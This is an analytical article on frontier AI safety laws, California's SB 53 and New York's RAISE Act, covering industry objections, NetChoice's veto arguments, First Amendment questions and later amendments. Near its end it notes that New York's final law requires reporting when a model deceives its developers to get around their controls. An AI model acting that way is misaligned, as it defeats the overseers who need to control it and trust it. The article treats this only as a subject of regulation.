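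### The groups that did argue in Sacramento

The committee quoted at length from a joint letter by the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet, another technology trade group. The three groups welcomed the September changes but opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it.

They argued that the law should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size, since a small company could build a dangerous model. The working group had also warned against thresholds based on company size, so this objection had good support. But the objection was a reason to cover more companies, and the September amendments had already given smaller frontier developers some duties. Even without the revenue test, the law would not cover dangerous models trained with less than 10^26 operations.

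The three groups also wanted the bill to say that developers aren't responsible for models that unrelated parties have substantially changed. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a comparison of the two bills by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that SB 53 drops SB 1047's duty to prevent downstream misuse and imposes no downstream liability. That removes much of the groups' concern, but it doesn't settle who should report an incident involving a modified model.

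Their objection to the whistleblower rules was weaker. They said existing law was enough because it protects employees who report illegal conduct. But the working group had pointed out that this leaves a gap, because releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may be dangerous without being illegal.

Their objection to the penalties was stronger. They thought $1 million was excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct violations. A correction period limited to harmless mistakes, like the one in the July version, would have met this concern without excusing a developer that ignored its framework. They also said that 15 days might be too short to establish all the facts of an incident, but the law requires only a short initial statement, which the developer can amend.

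Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. In a letter quoted in the committee's July analysis, the group called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and warned that published reports could expose weaknesses to attackers. The bill lets developers redact material for security reasons, but they must describe and justify what they remove. In the same letter, the group criticized a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", which was SB 1047's test, not SB 53's.

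Anthropic supported the bill. It told the committee that it would prefer federal rules, but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington." It liked that the bill relied on disclosure rather than SB 1047's technical mandates, and argued that without a legal minimum, competition could push companies to cut back their safety programmes. Anthropic had an interest in the bill, since it already published a framework and the law would hold its rivals to similar practices. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, because companies can most easily abandon voluntary promises when those promises are hardest to keep.

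After the signing, Meta, a NetChoice member, called the law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

### Which objections to SB 1047 survived

SB 53 addressed the more technical complaints in the 2024 joint letter. It has no cost test based on cloud prices. It also drops SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and the shutdown requirement that had worried open-source developers. As a result, a company can release a model it knows to be dangerous if it makes the required disclosures and its own framework allows the release.

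The letter's main objection, that the state should regulate misuse and not development, still applies. So does the complaint that the harms are theoretical, but by July 2025 the committee had better evidence against it from the developers themselves. Google had written that revisions of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in the next few months might be able to help significantly with major cyberattacks. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The signatories had also complained that CalCompute was only a plan, and it still was.

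SB 53 did not resolve Newsom's objections to SB 1047, which he had faulted for covering only the largest models and for not keeping pace with the technology. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. It is also harder to update than SB 1047 would have been, since only the legislature can change its threshold. The biggest change was a lighter burden on developers.

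### The law since January 2026

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Before then, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce California's new AI laws, according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025). A month after the law took effect, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law and predicted that audits might return under California's next governor, longform.social reported.

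New York reused much of the law, and legislators in Michigan, Massachusetts and Illinois took up similar bills. Congressional Republicans pushed to override such laws, an effort that Wiener compared to "a Night of the Living Dead" in an interview with The New Republic. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal standard in place of the state's, if the federal standard is at least as strict.

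Outsiders can read the companies' frameworks and transparency reports, but they can't use California's public records law to get incident reports, whistleblower reports or summaries of internal risks. The state's first anonymised reports on incidents and whistleblowers are due by January 2027.

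## New York's RAISE Act: the veto request and the rewritten law

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. The New York bill resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53, because it would have barred companies from releasing models that were too dangerous.

### The bill that passed in June 2025

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text the legislature approved, applied to "large developers", meaning companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. A model counted as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing.

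The bill also covered cheaper models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. It applied only if the computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. A startup that distilled someone else's model would still have had no duties unless its own total spending passed $100 million.

"Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

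Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety framework, publish a redacted copy and put appropriate safeguards in place. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban also covered most of a company's own uses of its model, because the bill counted them as deployment.

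Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general and the state's emergency services division. Stolen model weights or a failed safety control could count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, as long as it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, as well as a court order. Private citizens could not sue under the act. Davis Wright Tremaine listed an annual independent audit among the bill's requirements, but the text that passed does not require one.

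### Misuse and the car maker

Five days after the vote, *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025) asked Hochul, on behalf of NetChoice, to reject the bill. It objected that the bill would add to a patchwork of state laws, blame developers for other people's misuse, set vague standards, slow innovation and compel speech. NetChoice repeated these objections the next day in a press release, *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act*, which called the bill "a legal minefield".

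The bill's penalties were for a developer's own failures, such as publishing no framework, leaving out safeguards, hiding an incident or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Hedger wrote that the bill sought to "hold AI developers liable for the misuse of their technology," but a criminal's misuse of a model was not a violation in itself. The attorney general could not have penalized a developer under the bill if it had met all its duties and someone still used its model to build a weapon.

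Misuse did matter indirectly, since developers had to test whether people could misuse their models. But the bill treated harm done by another person as the result of a developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in the harm. The person's conduct also had to be a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and one the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced. Hedger complained about liability for "unforeseen, creative misuses", but this clause excluded roughly that kind of harm.

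Hedger compared AI developers to car makers, who aren't liable when a driver speeds. But American law does hold car makers liable for defective designs. If a fuel tank bursts into flames in a minor collision, the manufacturer may have to pay even though a careless driver caused the crash. Courts commonly consider whether the danger was foreseeable and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced it. The RAISE Act's clause on harm by other people set much the same tests and used the words "alternative design".

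The bill's Senate sponsor had also compared AI to cars. In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags. His comparison fits the bill better than Hedger's, because the bill mostly covered precautions the manufacturer controls.

Gounardes's comparison to cars is also imperfect. Engineers have decades of crash data and agreed tests for brakes and seatbelts, but AI developers have no agreed test for whether a model is safe enough to release. A company could accept responsibility for its designs and still not know what the law required.

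### Vague standards

Hedger thought terms like "unreasonable risk" and "reasonable protections" were "perilously ambiguous" for a technology with so many uses. He also objected to a duty to predict "reasonably foreseeable" misuses, but the bill contained no such duty. That phrase appears only in the clause that protects developers from blame for other people's actions.

Words like "reasonable" are common in law, and SB 1047 also relied on them. But the RAISE Act, unlike SB 1047, had no list of factors for a court to consider, and it gave no agency the power to write clarifying rules. A company could face a $10 million penalty before anyone was hurt, so it had good reason to want more detail.

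Hedger could have made a stronger case by citing the definition of a safety incident, which included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". AI agents routinely take steps that no user has specifically requested, so a developer would have had to decide quickly which of those steps were evidence of a growing risk of critical harm.

Hochul agreed that the bill was too vague. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

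### Lost innovation

Hedger predicted that companies would divert money from research to compliance and that this would delay useful AI in medicine and climate science. He gave no estimate of the cost and no example of a product that a similar law had delayed. He compared the bill to European regulation, as the 2024 joint letter had done with SB 1047.

He also wrote that state-by-state rules would put New York companies at a competitive disadvantage. The RAISE Act would not have done that, because it applied the same rules to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating in New York, wherever the developer had its headquarters.

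However, the ban on risky releases drew no clear line between reasonable and unreasonable risk, so a cautious company might have held back a useful model for longer than the law required. How much that would have mattered depends on how often a model's risk is borderline, which Hedger didn't discuss.

### Compelled speech and *NetChoice v. Bonta*

Hedger's constitutional objection relied on a case that NetChoice had partly won. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required many online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children, including by exposing them to harmful content. NetChoice sued before the law took effect.

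In August 2024 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled on an early injunction in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*. California had argued that the reporting requirement regulated business conduct, not speech. The judges disagreed. Their opinion, written by Smith (2024), found that the requirement "clearly compels speech by requiring covered businesses to opine on potential harm", as quoted in the National Law Review.

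The judges applied strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that its law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. They concluded that the reporting requirement would probably fail this test. They lifted the injunction on other parts of the law, including limits on collecting and selling children's data.

Some lawyers expected the ruling to affect AI laws. The law professor Goldman (2024) welcomed the decision in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* and predicted that it would help invalidate other laws requiring risk assessments. Hedger argued that the RAISE Act created the same problem by making companies describe how they would "reduce the risk of critical harm".

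Both duties require a company to write about dangers its product might pose. But California wanted businesses to give opinions on a disputed subject, the effect of online content on children. A business that took its own report seriously might show children less lawful speech. New York mainly wanted companies to describe their own practices, such as their tests and security measures.

That difference matters because courts apply a more lenient standard to some required commercial disclosures. In its 2026 letter on Connecticut's SB 5, NetChoice noted that this standard covers "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a transaction. A developer's statement that it tests its models for help with bioweapons is factual, though a court might not treat it as a term of a transaction. Whether a safeguard "appropriately" reduces a risk is more a matter of opinion. The objection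 therefore has some force, but less than Hedger's phrase "the same First Amendment problem" suggests.

The Ninth Circuit's rulings also don't bind federal courts in New York, which is in a different circuit. No court appears to have ruled on a frontier AI disclosure law. The Ninth Circuit issued a second opinion in the children's case in March 2026. According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), the judges found that NetChoice hadn't met the demanding standard for blocking the law's definition of covered businesses, but that some restrictions on data use and manipulative design were probably too vague. If NetChoice challenges a frontier AI law, a vagueness argument may help it as much as a compelled speech argument.

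### How Hochul rewrote the act

The bill didn't reach Hochul until December, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). She had proposed replacing its text with California's, and legislators won back some stronger terms before she signed it on 19 December. The legislators then repealed the June text and substituted a new one, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026.

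The table compares the June bill with its replacement in the Assembly's copy of the amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates |
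| Scale of harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Dangerous models | No deployment if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; developers must follow their own frameworks |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, including many near misses | 72 hours, mostly after actual harm; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
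| Highest penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general and emergency services division | Adds an office with power to make rules, paid for by large developers |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The final law still covers some near misses. Developers must report when a model deceives them to get around their controls outside a test, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

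In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors celebrated the signing as a victory over "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". Berman and Oberfield thought the changes had weakened the bill considerably. They are clearly right about the penalties and the release ban, although the lower casualty threshold and the new office strengthened the law in other ways.

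The rewrite removed most of what Hedger had objected to about developer liability. It also made compliance more predictable, because each company now defines its own danger thresholds and the state checks whether the company keeps to them. But the law still contains wording that NetChoice considers vague. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk", and NetChoice complained in May 2026 that the same wording in Connecticut's SB 5 set no minimum probability.

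The final law may be more vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge than the June bill was. Large developers must now publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. Publishing these summaries is closer to giving an opinion on potential harm than describing a testing procedure is.

### What begins on 1 January 2027

Large frontier developers must register with the new oversight office and pay a share of its costs. Those that are privately held must also name anyone who owns 5 percent or more of the company. A developer that fails to register can be fined $1,000 a day.

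Most of the other duties match SB 53's, including the duties to publish safety frameworks, report on new models and provide confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. As in California, smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, the attorney general's penalties apply only to large developers, and the public can't use the state's records law to obtain incident reports.

The state has started preparing to enforce the law. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported in September that Marc Gilman, a former compliance chief at an AI security company, would oversee the rollout. Registration opened on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes'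 *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

No NetChoice statement on the signing or the final text has surfaced, nor has a lawsuit against the RAISE Act. NetChoice has sued New York over other laws. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, announced a suit on 13 November over social media warning labels. Dickerson (2026), in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*, reported another over the state's SAFE for Kids Act.

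### Did a patchwork appear?

Hedger had warned Hochul of a "fractured and potentially contradictory web of state laws", but he didn't name another state's law that conflicted with the RAISE Act. New York has since brought its law closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. Tech:NYC (2025), a local industry group, called the alignment "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy".

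The remaining differences create extra work for companies but no conflicting requirements. A company that meets New York's deadline for reporting an incident also meets California's longer one, though it must file with both states. New York also requires registration and fees, but its act lacks California's whistleblower rules.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, describes SB 315, SB 53 and the RAISE Act in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) as all built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes so quickly.

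Hedger was therefore right that more states would legislate and that their rules would differ. On the evidence so far, he was wrong to expect "an untenable compliance nightmare" for frontier developers. A company with more than $500 million in revenue can adapt one framework for three states and hire an auditor. The laws could still diverge further, since New York's office can add reporting requirements and Hochul has suggested looking into an AI "kill switch".

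### The federal alternative

Hedger asked Hochul to encourage a national approach instead. In *White House Releases AI Framework to Govern Tech for Americans Nationwide* (2026), NetChoice welcomed a White House blueprint for federal legislation. In its July filing to the Federal Trade Commission, NetChoice (2026) suggested that the agency report to Congress on conflicting state laws.

A bipartisan House draft bill in June would have stopped states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

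Federal preemption might also bring stricter rules than the states have now. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. New York had just dropped its own ban on releasing unsafe models.

By late November, tech companies had lost the preemption fight "in the Senate and in Connecticut", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats had also won majorities in both houses of Congress. In early December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described three major federal proposals on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws.
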